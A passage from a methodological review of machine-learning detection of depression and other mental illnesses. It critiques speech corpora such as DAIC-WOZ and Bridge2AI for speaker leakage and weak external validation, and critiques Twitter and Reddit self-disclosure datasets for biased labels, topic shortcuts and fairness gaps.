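DAIC-WOZ is not small for the field. *Voice-Based Screening of Depression and Anxiety Using Machine Learning and Deep Learning*, a review that accepted only corpora with clinical diagnoses, found a median of 118 participants.

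### What 66 papers reported

Danylenko and Unold (2025), in *Common Pitfalls and Recommendations for Use of Machine Learning*, searched for every paper up to September 2025 that used DAIC-WOZ to predict severity as a PHQ-8 score. They found 536 records, of which 66 papers were relevant enough to assess in detail. Only five described the data, model and training well enough for someone else to rebuild the experiment.

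| Practice | Papers (of 66) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the experiment only once | 54 | 81.8% |
| Gave the model the interviewer's words or voice | 28 | 42.4% |
| Reported a result on a held-out test set | 20 | 30.3% |
| Published the code | 10 | 15.2% |
| Did not say which part of the data the result came from | 8 | 12.1% |
| Had recordings of one person in both training and evaluation data | at least 6 | 9.1% |

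The last figure is a minimum, because another 16 papers described their data preparation too vaguely for Danylenko and Unold to tell. Twenty-eight papers included the interviewer's speech, so their models may have benefited from her follow-up questions. That count is also uncertain, because Danylenko and Unold could not determine whose speech the model had received in 17 papers.

Only five of the 66 papers met Danylenko and Unold's strict standard for reproducibility, but the other 61 results may still be correct. Papers most often failed the standard by leaving out training details, such as how many times the model went through the data. The low number of held-out tests is more worrying, because 46 papers reported no score that was clearly free of selection on the development set.

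### How good is an average error of five points?

A severity model's mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between its predictions and the true scores. If a model predicts 8 for someone who scored 12, and 5 for someone who scored 3, its errors are 4 and 2, so its MAE is 3.

Danylenko and Unold argue that papers should also report R², which only four of the 66 did. It compares the model with a program that gives everyone the average score:

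R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of the squared distances of the true scores from their average)

A perfect model has an R² of 1. Predicting the average true score for everyone gives an R² of 0, and a negative R² means the model did worse than that.

Among the five reproducible papers, the MAE on the test set ranged from 3.66 to 5.42. Danylenko and Unold compared these figures with the standard deviation of the PHQ-8 scores, which is 6.47 in the official test set. This comparison makes the models look better than they are, because the standard deviation squares the distances from the average score before averaging them, which gives extra weight to extreme scores. It is fairer to compare the MAE with the mean absolute deviation, the average distance from the average score, because a program that predicted the average for everyone would have this MAE. If scores are roughly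 normally distributed, the mean absolute deviation is about 0.8 times the standard deviation, or 5.2 here, though this figure is approximate because PHQ-8 scores are skewed.

By this measure, the weakest result in the five papers was no better than guessing the average. The strongest beat that guess by about a point and a half, but it came from a model that used the interviewer's questions.

### When the same voice is in both sets

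Zuo and Mak explain subject leakage with an extreme case. If a training set contains two speakers, one depressed and one healthy, a model can reach a perfect score by telling the two voices apart. This is harder with a hundred speakers but still possible, and recognising a speaker's voice is easier than recognising their mood.

Danylenko and Unold measured how much leakage inflates scores on DAIC-WOZ. They set aside a fifth of the participants as a test set and cut everyone's speech into utterances of 10 to 30 seconds, each labelled with the speaker's PHQ-8 score. They then split the remaining data into training and validation (development) sets in two ways. The leak-free version kept all of a person's utterances in one set. The leaky version split the utterances at random, so most speakers ended up in both sets. The table gives averages over 25 training runs per version for the models that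 used only audio.

| Audio model | Validation MAE | Validation R² | MAE on new people | R² on new people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without leakage | 4.98 | −0.25 | 5.00 | −0.06 |
| With leakage | 3.60 | 0.26 | 5.37 | −0.25 |
| Always guessing the training average | – | – | 5.15 | −0.10 |

With leakage, the model seemed to predict severity to within 3.6 points, matching the best published systems. On new people, it did worse than the leak-free model and worse than guessing. Because of the leakage, the validation score kept improving as the model learned to recognize the speakers. This hid the model's poor performance and also made it worse, because training went on for longer.

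Leakage had less effect on the text model. It lowered the validation MAE from 4.76 to 4.51, which could be chance, and made no difference when the model was tested on new people. A short passage of transcript presumably reveals less about who is speaking than a recording does.

Danylenko and Unold conclude that without leakage their models did worse than guessing the average. This is slightly too harsh for the audio model, whose MAE on new people was 5.00, against 5.15 for guessing, and whose R² was also a little better. Both R² values are negative because the formula compares predictions with the average score of the test participants, which nobody could have known beforehand. An advantage of 0.15 points on a 24-point scale would still be of no use to a clinic. The result is also weak evidence about the best a model could do, because a person may show signs of depression in only a few utterances,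 and this design labelled every utterance with the person's full score.

Leakage can also enter through artificial data. To enlarge a small training set, some teams blend the measurements of two participants to create an artificial third. Hamza-Cherif and Settouti built a version in which one of the two could come from the test set, so information about test participants leaked into the training data. Macro F1 was 27 to 33 percentage points higher than in a version without this leak. The versions also differed in other ways, such as the number of blended examples, so the leak may not account for the whole increase. A team that blends participants before splitting the data could make this mistake even if no real recording appears in both sets.

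### Twenty-five studies of the voice

*The Illusion of Detection*, by Sha, Qualter and colleagues, re-examined 25 studies that used deep learning to detect depression from audio. An earlier review had selected these studies, partly for their clearer reporting. Twenty of them used DAIC-WOZ. Twelve had leakage or were at high risk of it, and only one used several random seeds.

To compare the results, Sha and colleagues calculated Youden's J:

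J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

A perfect model has a J of 1. A program that guesses, or gives everybody the same answer, has a J of about 0, however many people in the sample are ill. A model can therefore have high accuracy but a low J. One model in the set, by Chlasta and colleagues (2019), had an accuracy of 78% but a J of 0.14. It classified every healthy person correctly but identified only 14% of the depressed people.

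The 25 values of J range from −0.06 to 0.95. Five of the six highest come from the 12 studies with suspected leakage, so leakage may explain the near-perfect scores. It does not explain why the typical study scores well, because the median J is 0.63 in those 12 studies and 0.66 in the other 13. Single runs and selection on the development set could have inflated results in both groups.

The count of 12 is debatable. Sha and colleagues suspect two of the studies only because the training and validation curves look too similar. They list a third because it "focuses on identifying speakers", yet Zuo and Mak describe the same work as a method for making a model ignore who is speaking.

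### The Bridge2AI recordings

Sha and colleagues also ran their own experiments on Bridge2AI, a collection of voice recordings from 833 people at five specialty clinics in North America. The patients had neurological, mood, voice or other disorders, and recording equipment varied between clinics. Participants filled in the PHQ-9, and Sha and colleagues used the usual cut-off of 10.

The first test of leakage used a very simple program that finds the five training recordings most similar to a given recording and assigns the label that most of them have. The program was trained on the first halves of recordings and tested on the second halves. When the test speakers were all new, J was 0.11. When the training set could include the test speakers' first halves, J rose to 0.28 and sensitivity from 0.42 to 0.60, while accuracy rose only from 0.65 to 0.67. All participants had read the same short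 passage about rainbows, so the program could only have been matching voices. Accuracy also varied with the choice of seed, from 0.50 to 0.76 over 50 seeds.

They then used four standard kinds of model to try to detect depression in new speakers. The average J was 0.08 for logistic regression and between 0.00 and 0.02 for the other three. The random forest, one of those three, was 78% accurate but identified only 14% of the depressed participants.

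From this, Sha and colleagues conclude that they found no reliable evidence that mental disorders can be detected from audio. That conclusion is broader than their test. Only about 100 participants were depressed, so a typical test set contained about 20 of them. The published counts, 100 depressed and 678 not, add up to 778, although the stated total is 773. Three of the four models used just 11 acoustic measurements, such as speaking rate and variation in pitch, and none of the four was tuned. Many participants also had illnesses that alter the voice, which could mask a small effect of depression. Sha and colleagues trained the models on Bridge2AI itself, so the experiment does not show how a model trained on DAIC-WOZ would perform on Bridge2AI.

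It also cannot show whether word choice indicates depression, since everyone read the same words. The best leak-free evidence on that question comes from Ishikawa and Duke, who tested on each of the 275 participants in E-DAIC after training on all the others. A text model trained on the corpus had an AUC of 0.65, and the general-purpose language model that estimated PHQ-8 scores from the whole conversation had one of 0.83. A system that combined the two found 54 of the 86 depressed people and wrongly flagged 34 of the other 189, for a J of 0.45. Hamza-Cherif and Settouti's leak-free model had a J of 0.08, calculated from the sensitivity and specificity they report.

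The transcripts therefore do contain information about depression, though some of it may come from Ellie's questions.

### Women, men and pitch

A person's sex is almost as easy to tell from their voice as their identity, and in the DAIC-WOZ training set a larger share of the women than of the men are depressed. In *Gender Bias in Depression Detection Using Audio Features*, Bailey and Plumbley tested whether models use this difference to predict depression. They rebuilt DepAudioNet, which analyses a spectrogram, a picture of how much energy the voice has at each frequency, and retrained it on 14 recordings each of depressed women, depressed men, healthy women and healthy men.

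Balancing the data lowered DepAudioNet's macro F1 from 0.63 to 0.54, which suggests that the model had relied on gender. Bailey and Plumbley also built models that worked directly from the sound wave. Balancing changed these models' scores less, between a 5% fall and a 3% rise, so they may have relied less on gender.

Balancing lowered the F1 score for depressed women in all six pairs of models and raised it for depressed men in five. This would be expected if the original models predicted depression too often for women and too rarely for men. But the development set contains only seven depressed women and five depressed men, so these scores depend on very few people.

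Since Bailey and Plumbley published this in 2020, researchers have developed more ways to deal with the problem. Zuo and Mak tried to remove everything that identifies a speaker, which should include much of what identifies their sex. In their model, one network compresses the measurements of a voice into a shorter list of numbers, and a second network rebuilds the measurements from that list. They also tell the second network who is speaking, so the list does not have to contain that information. They then use only the list to detect depression. On the test set, this method raised the average macro F1 from 0.56 for compression alone to 0.60.

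The newer interviews in E-DAIC can also be used to check whether a model has learned to treat a man's voice as a sign of health. Most of the 86 participants are men and 29 are depressed, so such a model would miss many of the depressed participants.

### Models tested on another corpus

Within the DAIC family of datasets, those 86 people are the closest to an external test group. Hamza-Cherif and Settouti trained a model on the original 189 participants and tested it on this newer group, where it had an AUC of 0.68. They call this generalisation within a family, since the same project interviewed both groups with the same virtual character. By contrast, *Use and Performance of Language-based Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* lists a 2025 system by Zhang and colleagues, evaluated on DAIC-WOZ and E-DAIC, as externally validated, although most of the interviews in E-DAIC are also in DAIC-WOZ.

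Ishikawa and Duke tested two published systems on unrelated corpora without retraining them. One analyses text and was trained on CMDC, a set of Chinese interviews on which it has an AUC of 0.98. The other is the Italian system trained on ANDROIDS, and the table shows the results for its audio component. MODMA and PDCH, like CMDC, are Chinese.

| Model | Tested on | People | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
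| Chinese text model | MODMA | 36 | 0.67 |
| Chinese text model | PDCH, three definitions of depression | 62 | 0.42 to 0.56 |
| Chinese text model | E-DAIC | 275 | 0.58 |
| Chinese text model | ANDROIDS | 116 | 0.47 |
| Italian audio model | CMDC | 78 | 0.77 |
| Italian audio model | PDCH | 62 | 0.63 |
| Italian audio model | E-DAIC | 275 | 0.52 |
| Italian audio model | MODMA | 36 | 0.48 |

The Chinese model did poorly on other Chinese interviews, and a change of language cannot explain this. On MODMA it still ranked people somewhat better than chance, but its macro F1 was 0.27, about the same as if it had given all 36 people the same label. Its cut-off for classifying someone as depressed did not work on the new interviews. A clinic could correct this by resetting the cut-off on its own patients, but it would first need labels for some of them.

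The Italian audio model's 0.77 on Chinese speakers is the best result in the table, and it is encouraging because the two corpora differ in both language and recording site. But the same model performed close to chance on E-DAIC and MODMA, so what it learned transfers to only some corpora.

Combining several corpora to address these problems can create a new shortcut. Polak, Dudek and Hemmerling (2026), in *A corpus-only AUC diagnostic for pooled speech-based depression detection*, combined recordings of 590 people from five corpora in English, Chinese and Italian, including DAIC-WOZ. The share of depressed people ranges from 11% in one Chinese corpus to 52% in ANDROIDS. A program could therefore appear to detect depression by recognising which corpus a recording came from and using that corpus's share of depressed people as the score.

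Polak and colleagues calculated the AUC of a program that scores each person only by the share of depressed people in their corpus. The 150 depressed and 440 healthy people form 66,000 pairs of one depressed and one healthy person. The program ranks 39,592 of these pairs correctly because the depressed person comes from the corpus with the higher share. In another 12,808 pairs, both people come from the same corpus and tie, which counts as half. The AUC is therefore (39,592 + 6,404) / 66,000, or 0.70. Real models could easily use this shortcut, since a simple classifier identified the corpus from the sound with at least 97.5% accuracy.

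When Polak and colleagues trained on all five corpora together and tested on new speakers from them, the AUC was between 0.63 and 0.73, depending on the voice measurements used. When they trained on four corpora and tested on the fifth, it was between 0.43 and 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. They then removed people until every corpus had the same share of depressed participants. For one set of voice measurements, this cut the gap between the two tests from 0.21 to 0.02, while removing a similar number of people without changing the shares left the gap almost unchanged. The estimates are imprecise, partly because two of the Chinese corpora have only 21 depressed people between them, and more elaborate models might transfer better. Still, a team that pools corpora should report the AUC of the shortcut of predicting depression from the corpus alone, since calculating it requires only the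 size of each corpus and its number of depressed people.

Gonzalez-Machorro, Reichel and colleagues (2025) make the most direct claim that a DAIC-WOZ model works on speakers outside that dataset, in *Speech-Based Depressive Mood Detection in the Presence of Multiple Sclerosis*. They trained on DAIC-WOZ and tested on 50 Swiss German speakers with multiple sclerosis, who described the weather and recalled a neutral memory. For their best model, which used an estimate of how positive or negative a voice sounds, the average of sensitivity and specificity was 74%, or a Youden's J of about 0.47.

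But only four of the 50 patients with multiple sclerosis were depressed, and the published figures appear to combine the patients with the DAIC-WOZ test set. The sensitivity of 76% fits 13 of 17 depressed people detected, and DAIC-WOZ supplied 13 of the 17. On DAIC-WOZ alone, the same type of model with the same input detected all 13 depressed participants, so the model may have missed all four depressed patients with multiple sclerosis.

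Other recent tests are also too small to support firm conclusions. *Do Depressive Facial Patterns Transfer Across Cultures and Contexts?* (2026) reports that yes-or-no classification transferred fairly well between E-DAIC and a German trial, but predictions of severity collapsed. Its models used faces instead of speech, and the German test sets had at most 13 people. *Layer-wise Cross-Lingual Depression Detection from Speech* (2026) tests transfer between English and Mandarin on test sets of 23 and 10 people.

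Scores can drop even when the language and the task stay the same. In *Validating objective and scalable speech markers of depression*, Menne, Dörr and colleagues (2026) trained models on recordings from a hospital in Aachen, where an earlier model of theirs had reached an AUC of 0.93. When they tested the new models on 39 people at a clinic in Oldenburg, the AUC was 0.63. Both groups spoke German and told one happy and one unhappy story.

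Menne and colleagues found part of the reason in jitter and shimmer, two measures of small irregularities in the voice. When telling the unhappy story, depressed people had higher jitter and shimmer than healthy people in Aachen, but lower in Oldenburg. The researchers attribute the reversal to differences in recording conditions. The lengths of pauses and utterances were related to depression in the same way at both clinics, so timing is a better candidate for a sign of depression that stays consistent when the microphone changes.

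## Twitter and Reddit datasets: labels from people who announce a diagnosis

Social media data avoids some of the problems of recorded interviews. There are no interviewer questions that could reveal the diagnosis, microphones don't differ between clinics, and a platform holds the words of far more people than a hospital could record. But posts come without a diagnosis, so researchers look for users who say they have one and use that statement as the label.

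Of the 102 datasets that Harrigian and colleagues surveyed, 43 used automatic phrase matching, and 23 of those also had labels checked by hand. Twenty-four datasets labeled people by the online communities they took part in, and 22 used clinical questionnaires.

### How to build a self-disclosure dataset

CLPsych 2015, the most reused of these datasets, is named after a workshop on computational linguistics and clinical psychology that used it in a competition. It covers about 1,800 Twitter users, some with self-reported depression or PTSD. According to *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* (Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze, 2021), its makers searched public tweets from 2008 to 2013 for phrases such as "I have been diagnosed with". Clinical and computational researchers then read the matches and removed those that did not seem genuine. For comparison, the makers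 randomly selected other users of similar ages and genders, which a program had guessed from each user's language. They collected up to 3,000 recent tweets from each person.

The Reddit Self-reported Depression Diagnosis dataset (RSDD) is much larger, and its makers took more trouble to remove giveaways. Yates, Cohan and Goharian (2017), in *Depression and Self-Harm Risk Assessment in Online Forums*, built it in five steps:

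1. They searched Reddit posts from January 2006 to October 2016 for phrases such as "I was just diagnosed with depression". They dropped anyone who had written fewer than 100 posts before that one.
2. Three people without clinical training read each remaining match. A user stayed in if at least two of them thought the user was claiming a diagnosis. Common false matches were hypotheticals, denials and quotations of somebody else.
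3. As possible controls, they took users who had never posted in a mental-health subreddit (a subreddit is a forum within Reddit devoted to one theme) and had never used a term related to depression or mental health.
4. They deleted every post by a diagnosed user that broke either of those rules. Otherwise a model could have found the diagnosed users by looking for the word "depression".
5. They matched each diagnosed user with the 12 controls whose choice of subreddits was most similar, considering only controls who had written about as many posts.

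For the last step, Yates and colleagues calculated the probability that each user would post in each subreddit and compared users by the Hellinger distance:

H = √( ½ × Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² )

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of the two users' posts in subreddit i. The distance is 0 if the users divide their posts among subreddits in the same way and 1 if they have no subreddit in common. Two users who each write half their posts in r/AskReddit and have no other subreddit in common are 0.71 apart. Without this matching, a model could tell the groups apart by their hobbies.

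RSDD has 9,210 diagnosed users and 107,274 controls, with a median of 646 posts per user. About 8% of its users are in the diagnosed group, close to the 7% of American adults whom Yates and colleagues cite as having had major depression in 2014. In the version of CLPsych 2015 that Aguirre and colleagues used, half the users are in the depressed group, which makes a given F1 score much easier to reach than on RSDD.

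Deleting the giveaway posts removes the listed terms from the diagnosed users' data in RSDD, but the control users never used those terms. The dataset therefore contains no healthy people who sometimes mention depression, perhaps because a friend has it or because they are joking. A program running on all of Reddit would encounter many such people, and researchers can't use RSDD to test how it would classify them.

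### Who announces a diagnosis

To enter the depressed group in RSDD, a person must have seen someone who could diagnose them, use Reddit, write there often, and be willing to mention the diagnosis in public in words that the search recognises. Each requirement excludes some people, and not at random. Aguirre and colleagues cite earlier research in which Black and Hispanic Americans were less likely than White Americans to receive treatment for depression, so the first requirement may already leave some groups underrepresented. The willingness to mention a diagnosis in public selects people who are unusually open about their health. Yates and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check whether the users were telling the truth.

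The choice of platform narrows the sample further. Of the 102 datasets in Harrigian and colleagues' survey, 47 came from Twitter and 22 came from Reddit. YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, then the three most widely used platforms in the world, each supplied fewer than ten. English was the main language of 85 datasets.

Cao, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning Approaches for Mental Illness Detection on Social Media*, found a similar pattern in 47 studies published after 2010, most of them about depression. Of these studies, 63.8% relied on Twitter and more than 90% on English. (The review also gives a count of 32 Twitter studies, which would be 68%, perhaps because eight studies used several platforms.) About 80% chose their users or posts by convenience or by keyword, and only about a third reported where the users lived. None had a sample that represented social-media users in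 general, a limitation the researchers acknowledged in over 90% of the studies.

Self-disclosure labels also don't show when a person was depressed. Depression comes and goes, but these datasets usually apply one label, based on a single statement, to everything a person wrote over months or years. Someone who mentions a 2009 diagnosis in 2013 may have been well for most of the time between. *Then and Now* (2022), a study of self-disclosed depression diagnoses, points out that earlier work had not examined how this affects what models learn. A model trained on these labels may pick up lasting traits of people who have had depression at some point, which are of little use for telling whether someone is getting worse this week.

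### Patients among the controls

Anyone building such a dataset cannot distinguish depressed people who never mention their depression online from healthy people. RSDD's filters cannot remove these people from the control group, and make them more likely to be included than depressed people who do discuss it, because a control must never have mentioned mental health.

Harrigian and colleagues estimate that about one in 20 controls drawn from a mainstream online community may be living with a condition such as depression. At that rate, RSDD would have about 5,360 such controls. If a perfect program flagged all of them along with the 9,210 diagnosed users, the 5,360 would be scored as false alarms, giving the program a precision of 0.63 and an F1 of 0.77. A worse program that found only people who write like those who disclosed a diagnosis could score higher. The true share of depressed controls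 in RSDD is unknown, and the filters probably lower it somewhat by removing people who discuss their depression without claiming a diagnosis.

Labels in the diagnosed group can be wrong too. According to Harrigian and colleagues, phrase matching may mistake a non-genuine disclosure for a real one up to 10% of the time. Human readers can catch many of these errors, but they can't identify controls who have a diagnosis and never mentioned it.

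### A test on patients

Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, tested whether models trained on such labels could recognise people with a clinical diagnosis of schizophrenia. They built three training sets from Twitter, each with a different substitute for a clinical diagnosis. The first contained followers of a schizophrenia support organisation, and the second contained people who had announced a diagnosis. For the third, two psychiatrists read each announcement along with the ten posts before and after it, and kept only the people whose announcements they judged genuine.

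The patients were 88 people aged 15 to 35 from psychiatric departments. They and 55 healthy volunteers gave the researchers their Facebook or Twitter archives. Ernala and colleagues trained a fourth model on data from most of this group and kept 20 patients and nine volunteers for the final test. All four models used frequent words and phrases together with counts of words in psychological categories.

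| Training label | People with the label | AUC within the training data | AUC on the patient test | Patients found (of 20) | False alarms (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a support organisation | 861 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 2 | 5 |
| Announced a diagnosis | 412 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 12 | 7 |
| Announced it, psychiatrists agreed | 153 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 15 | 8 |
| Clinical diagnosis | 68 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 14 | 1 |

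The model that performed best on data like its training data was the worst at distinguishing patients from healthy volunteers. Its AUC was 0.20, meaning it usually rated healthy volunteers as more likely to have schizophrenia than patients. Its strongest signs of illness were terms such as "mental health", "illness" and "help", which followers of a support organisation often use, whether they are patients, relatives or professionals. The patients seldom used these terms, but one healthy volunteer used them in jokes about being mentally ill, and the model flagged that person as ill. The model also treated swearing as a sign of health, so it missed a patient who swore often.

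Having psychiatrists check the announcements seems to help, but with nine healthy people in the test, the difference between 0.38 and 0.51 could be due to chance. Ernala and colleagues also compare F1 scores, which are misleading here because most people in the test are patients. The third model has an F1 of 0.70 and the patient model 0.80, while a program that flagged all 29 people would get 0.82. The false alarms are more informative. The third model flagged eight of the nine healthy volunteers, and the patient model flagged only one.

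The comparison also favours the patient model for reasons unrelated to labels. Its training and test participants came from the same recruitment, and 99% of their posts were from Facebook, while the other three models were trained on Twitter posts. Ernala and colleagues argue that the two platforms' language was equivalent, because numerical summaries of the words had a similarity of 0.98 for the patients and 0.84 for the volunteers. But on a closely related measure, the posts of the support organisation's followers had a similarity of 0.91 to the patients' posts, and they treat that as a sign of mismatch. The change of platform could account for a good part of the other models' failure.

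Some of the patient model's success may also come from distinguishing Facebook archives from Twitter archives. Facebook archives came from 73 of the 88 patients (83%) but only 32 of the 55 volunteers (58%). A classifier using only each archive's platform would have an AUC of 0.62 across all 143 people, well short of the patient model's 0.82.

Even with these reservations, the experiment shows that a high score within a self-disclosure dataset is no evidence that the model will work on patients. Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020), in *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, reached a related conclusion about depression without using patients. They found that their classifiers were substantially less accurate when moved from one platform to another, and that several confounding factors can make a classifier look better than it is.

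### Gender, race and errors

When Aguirre and colleagues studied the fairness of CLPsych 2015, most personal details had already been removed because of privacy rules, so they used a program to guess each user's gender and race from the words in their tweets. The program was right about 82% of the time for race and 83% for gender, and they kept only users for whom its confidence was at least 95%. They did the same with a larger collection of 1,400 depressed Twitter users and 1,400 controls, which includes part of CLPsych 2015.

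To estimate what a representative sample would look like, they combined the demographics of Twitter's American users with two national surveys of depression. White people and women were over-represented in both datasets, even after accounting for the higher rate of depression among women. Hispanic users were the most under-represented, and the CLPsych 2015 training set contained no Hispanic men.

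Aguirre and colleagues then trained a logistic regression model on each dataset and calculated F1 separately for four groups. Because so few users were Asian, Black or Hispanic, they grouped them as people of colour. On CLPsych 2015, the model did worst for women of colour, with an F1 of 0.41, against 0.77 for white women and 0.76 for men of colour. The table gives the results for the larger dataset, before and after the team removed people to change the balance.

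| Group | Everyone | Balanced to match a US survey | Equal numbers from each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Women of colour | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| White men | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Men of colour | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

Women of colour had the lowest score on one dataset and the highest on the other. A stable bias against one group would not produce this reversal, so the scores for the smaller groups probably depend on a handful of people. The published margins of error are tiny, often less than 0.01, but they appear to describe the average over 100 retrained models, not the uncertainty from testing so few people. The finding that a model can do well overall and very badly for one group is sound, but it is much less certain which group that will be.

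Balancing the data by taking equal numbers from each group improved one of the study's fairness measures from 0.18 to 0.12, but mostly because the model got worse for everyone except men of colour, who gained only 0.03. Matching the survey instead improved results for men of colour by 0.11 and worsened them less for the other groups. In a separate experiment with the same number of people from each group, the model still made more errors on people of colour, so their small numbers don't fully explain the errors.

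Differences in language may explain part of the rest. Frequent use of "I" and "we" is one of the best-known signs of depression, and in both datasets depressed white users used these words more than white controls. Aguirre and colleagues found no such difference among people of colour in CLPsych 2015 or among men of colour in the larger dataset. This could reflect a real difference in how people express depression, a possibility that a later study of Facebook posts tested with matched groups of Black and White Americans. It could also come from the labels, if depressed people of colour are less likely to get or announce a diagnosis and so end up among the controls more often.

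Guessing race from the same tweets used in the depression model is also somewhat circular. The program is most confident about people whose tweets best match the language it associates with a group. Aguirre and colleagues repeated the analysis with separate halves of each person's tweets and, for some users, with names instead of tweets. The results were similar, so this is a smaller concern than the low numbers.

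### Illness or topic

A classifier trained on self-disclosure labels can learn to detect what people write about instead of their mental health. In *The Divergence Hypothesis*, Hassan (2026) looked for signs of this in 12,906 Twitter and Reddit posts by comparing labels from human readers with those from automatic rules. The task was to detect stress or distress, not a diagnosis. One model used short fragments of words, which mostly reflect vocabulary, and another used 154 measures that Hassan calls style, such as sentence rhythm and negation. The table gives both models' macro F1 scores.

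| Posts | Source of the labels | Word fragments | Style | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Human readers | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Twitter | Human readers | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Twitter | Author disclosed a diagnosis | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Reddit | Forum or keywords | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.66 |

Adding word fragments to the style measures lowered the score by an average of 0.07 on the human labels and raised it by 0.02 on the automatic ones. Hassan concludes that vocabulary improves scores on automatic labels and style improves them on human labels. But the 0.02 average combines opposite results. With automatic labels, the fragments raised the score on the Twitter posts but lowered it on the Reddit posts, as they did with human labels. One of Hassan's checks on the overall effect was inconclusive (p = 0.092). Vocabulary and style are also not clearly separated, because 110 of the 154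 style measures belong to a block based on word lists for things like emotion and social life.

The Twitter results are more useful because both sets of labels come from the same corpus. Every model performed close to chance on the disclosure labels, probably because the rule marks every post by a diagnosed person as distressed, including posts about lunch or football. Llama 3, a general-purpose language model, found 98% of the distressed posts in the Reddit set that human readers had labelled, but only 20% of the supposedly distressed posts by people who had disclosed a diagnosis. Labels for people therefore can't safely be used as labels for their individual posts.

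Miranda e Silva, Rodrigues and Vital Brazil (2026), in *On the interface between linguistics, computer science and psychiatry*, tested how well a model can classify posts after most of the obvious topics are removed. They trained BERT, an older language model that researchers often adapt to classification, to separate 15,639 Reddit posts by 183 people who said they had schizophrenia from the same number by 428 controls. They removed posts from mental-health subreddits, keeping one medical forum for a later check, and took both groups' posts from the same 114 subreddits.

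The model was correct about 70% of the time. An earlier, similar BERT model had an F1 above 0.91, but its makers removed only very short posts and posts from the schizophrenia forum. Miranda e Silva and colleagues attribute the difference to their stricter filtering. This is plausible, but they did not train a second model on an unfiltered version of their own data, and the two datasets may differ in other ways.

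The model was more accurate on longer posts, although length explained only about 2% of the variation. It was also more accurate in subreddits where people write about themselves or give advice, such as r/Christianity, than in those built around pictures. In the medical forum, it was more likely to identify a person with schizophrenia when the post named the illness or a drug for it, but this finding rests on only 18 posts. Accuracy was the same when the schizophrenia group included only the 124 users who explicitly mentioned a diagnosis.

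Even 70% may be too high. The study describes splitting posts into training and test sets but does not mention keeping each person's posts in the same set. The schizophrenia group averaged 85 posts per person, so if the split ignored authorship, nearly everyone in that group would have posts in both sets. The model could then have scored higher by recognising individual writers, the same leakage that inflated scores on DAIC-WOZ.

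### A standard set of Reddit data

Hasan and Saquer (2026), in *A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection*, argue for common datasets because scores can't be compared when each team collects and filters its own posts. They offer four datasets that other researchers can download. The first has 37,821 posts labelled as suicidal or not. The second has about 23,000 posts by people with bipolar disorder and 26,000 other posts. The third has 144,000 posts for detecting any mental disorder, and the fourth has 105,000 posts divided equally among six disorders and a control class.

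Sharing the posts also lets anyone check them for shortcuts, and the scores already published on these four datasets suggest that they contain some. The scores range from 88% to an F1 of 99.5%, the highest being for telling people with any disorder from controls. A program needs no knowledge of mental illness to tell these two groups apart, because the disorder posts come from forums such as r/depression and r/schizophrenia, and the control posts from forums on politics, sports and bicycle touring. Common phrases in the disorder posts include "my psychiatrist" and "antipsychotics". A quarter of the control posts contain a web link, compared with 3% of the disorder posts.

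Hasan and Saquer tested the same task on forums that the model had not seen, and the F1 was still 96%. But the new test again contrasted mental-health forums (borderline personality disorder and social anxiety) with forums on unrelated topics (travel and geopolitics). Human readers agreed closely on the labels in samples of 1% to 2% of the posts. For the general-disorder data, however, they were told to mark posts that mentioned mental illness, emotional disturbance or a diagnosis. Their high agreement therefore confirms that the posts are about mental health, but doesn't establish whether the writers are ill.

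The bipolar dataset is a harder test because some of its controls come from forums on depression and social anxiety. The six-disorder dataset is also more promising without its control class, since the disorder forums are much closer to one another in vocabulary than to the controls. Both would be more convincing if Hasan and Saquer removed the names of illnesses and drugs, as Yates and colleagues did for depression in 2017.

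### The use of large, unprompted samples

The size of these datasets solves one of the worst problems of the interview corpora, where a single person can visibly change a score. With a tenth of RSDD set aside for testing, each diagnosed user would change recall by only about 0.1 percentage points, and luck would hardly affect a comparison between two models. A dataset of that size could also contain enough people from smaller groups to measure their error rates, if someone recorded which groups they belonged to. But a larger sample does not correct errors that all its labels share, and its diagnosed group would still include only people who disclose a diagnosis.

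Posts written for friends or strangers also have an advantage over answers to a researcher because they can cover years, including the period before a diagnosis, which no interview can recover. These posts can still be prompted, since a post in r/AskReddit answers somebody's question and an advice forum invites people to describe their troubles. RSDD controls for much of this prompting by matching users by subreddit.

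These datasets are therefore most useful for developing methods and for finding possible signs of illness that researchers can check in patients. Some teams now also use them to tune large language models, which carries the labels' errors into newer systems. Ernala and colleagues suggest using the announcements to recruit people for a clinical study instead. Participants would have a diagnostic interview and could donate their posts. The interview would provide a more reliable label than the announcement, but people who never mention their illness online would still have to come from clinics, as the 88 patients did.

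## Facebook posts by Black and White Americans: depression markers that hold for one group

Aguirre and colleagues found evidence that pronouns may signal depression in White users but not in some groups of people of colour, though they relied on guesses about users' race and on publicly announced diagnoses. Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024), in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, instead studied 868 Americans, half of them Black and half White, who stated their own race, filled in the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire and gave the researchers access to their Facebook posts.

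### Why researchers count the word "I"

People with depression often dwell on their own thoughts and failings. Psychologists call this self-focused attention, and counting first-person singular pronouns ("I", "me", "my") is an easy way to estimate it. *A Meta-Analysis of Correlations Between Depression and First Person Singular Pronoun Use* (Edwards and Holtzman, 2017) pooled 21 correlations, many of them unpublished, from a total of 3,758 people. The overall correlation (r) was 0.13, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The link is reliable but far too weak to diagnose anyone, because a linear relation with pronoun use accounts for only 1.7% of the variation in depression (the square of r).

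Edwards and Holtzman concluded that the marker seemed useful "across demographic lines". Their summary reports that gender made no difference, but it gives no evidence about race.

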